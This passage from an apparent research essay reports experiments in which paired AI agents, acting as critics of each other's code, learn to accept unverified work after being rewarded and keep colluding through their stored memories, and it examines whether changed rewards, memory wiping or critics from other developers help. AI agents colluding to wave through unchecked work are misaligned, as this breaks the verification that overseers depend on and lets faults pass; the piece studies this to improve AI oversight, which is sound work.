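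Cahyono tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, 15 pairs of agents played until both had accepted without the log in two episodes. Cahyono then saved each pair's history and continued it under different conditions. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
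| The reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance cost 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are how often both agents accepted without the log. The reward started the collusion, but the agents' records of past episodes kept it going. When GPT-6-Luna agents could remember only their last five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

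When one agent was replaced with a fresh copy and the reward was off, the new agent always rejected unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models respectively. With the reward on, the new agent often learned to accept unverified work too. The pair colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh.

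The most reliable remedy was to make it possible for the agents to follow the rule. Cahyono told them that complete logs could now be sent, then planted faults in one agent's work. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Agents whose memories Cahyono had wiped before the same test accepted it in 0 of 45 cases for each model. These figures count accepted faults, unlike the percentages in the table, which count episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

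The agents were lenient about missing evidence, but GPT-6-Luna didn't seem loyal to its partners. In a smaller test, an auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the complete log, and the partner would lose 10 points if the agent honestly said "no". None of the 60 answers was a lie. When an agent's partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, the agent accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

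All the main results come from code-checking tasks. In a small trial that used database searches instead, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion.

### What a different reward can't fix

Increasing the critic's share of the penalty, r, gives it more reason to report the faults it suspects, but doesn't help it tell a faulty program from a sound one. Suppose a critic loses 0.25 points for a false alarm and gains r for a correct flag. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that the program with the empty-list crash is faulty, it will flag that program only if r is above about 12. At that r, it will also flag a sound program that it thinks has a 2% chance of being faulty.

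Training on labelled examples might repair the blind spot, because the labels show which programs fail. Such training could also correct the critic's taste. But if a judge model with the same taste decides who wins, a critic that attacks a polished wrong answer may rarely win, and a higher r won't change which critiques the judge prefers.

Habits are harder to assess. Cahyono's agents kept colluding despite a 10-point penalty, but they may have been cooperating for points, because the pair could still gain from it. Each agent earned 10 points when its verdict was right and another 10 when its partner's verdict on its own work was right. If 87% of the work is correct, as in Luo and colleagues' game, two agents that accept everything average 7.4 points each after the penalty, while two that reject everything average 2.6. Mutual acceptance earns more than mutual rejection whenever over 75% of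 the work is correct, even though each agent would gain by rejecting alone.

The runs in which the agents knew the reward had stopped are better evidence of habit, because the agents had no points left to gain. Changing r in those runs wouldn't affect their behavior unless they noticed the change and cared about it. The habit was stored in the agents' written records, which an operator can delete. Deleting them wouldn't remove the same habit if training had built it into the weights.

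### Would a critic from another developer help?

The usual remedy is to choose a critic from a different developer, or at least a different training run. This fits Drexler's argument for using diverse systems, but a different critic helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by about 14 points, from 60% to 74%.

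Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern among 130 models. When they compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, good critics will increasingly miss the same faults. Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, so they don't show whether newer models have become still more alike.

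A more accurate critic can still be the better choice, even if its errors match the author's more often. The earlier critic got 40% of the author's failed questions wrong and approved 24% of the author's errors. Suppose a stronger critic got only 20% of those questions wrong, but 74% of its wrong answers matched the author's. It would approve about 15% of the author's errors. Similarly, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including good judges mattered more than including different families.

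In Cahyono's experiment, too, using a model from a different developer did little to prevent collusion. With the reward on, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, compared with 38 of 90 runs where the same two models were paired and both agents were fresh. With the reward off, a fresh copy of the same model always refused to accept unverified work. For this kind of leniency, a clean memory and a better reward seem to matter more than a different developer.

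To address blind spots, a developer can measure how many faults a second critic catches that the current one misses, rather than relying on which company made it. Suppose the current critic misses 50 of 200 known faults in the author's work. A second critic that catches 150 of the 200, but only 5 of those 50, would add less than one that catches 120, including 30 of the 50.
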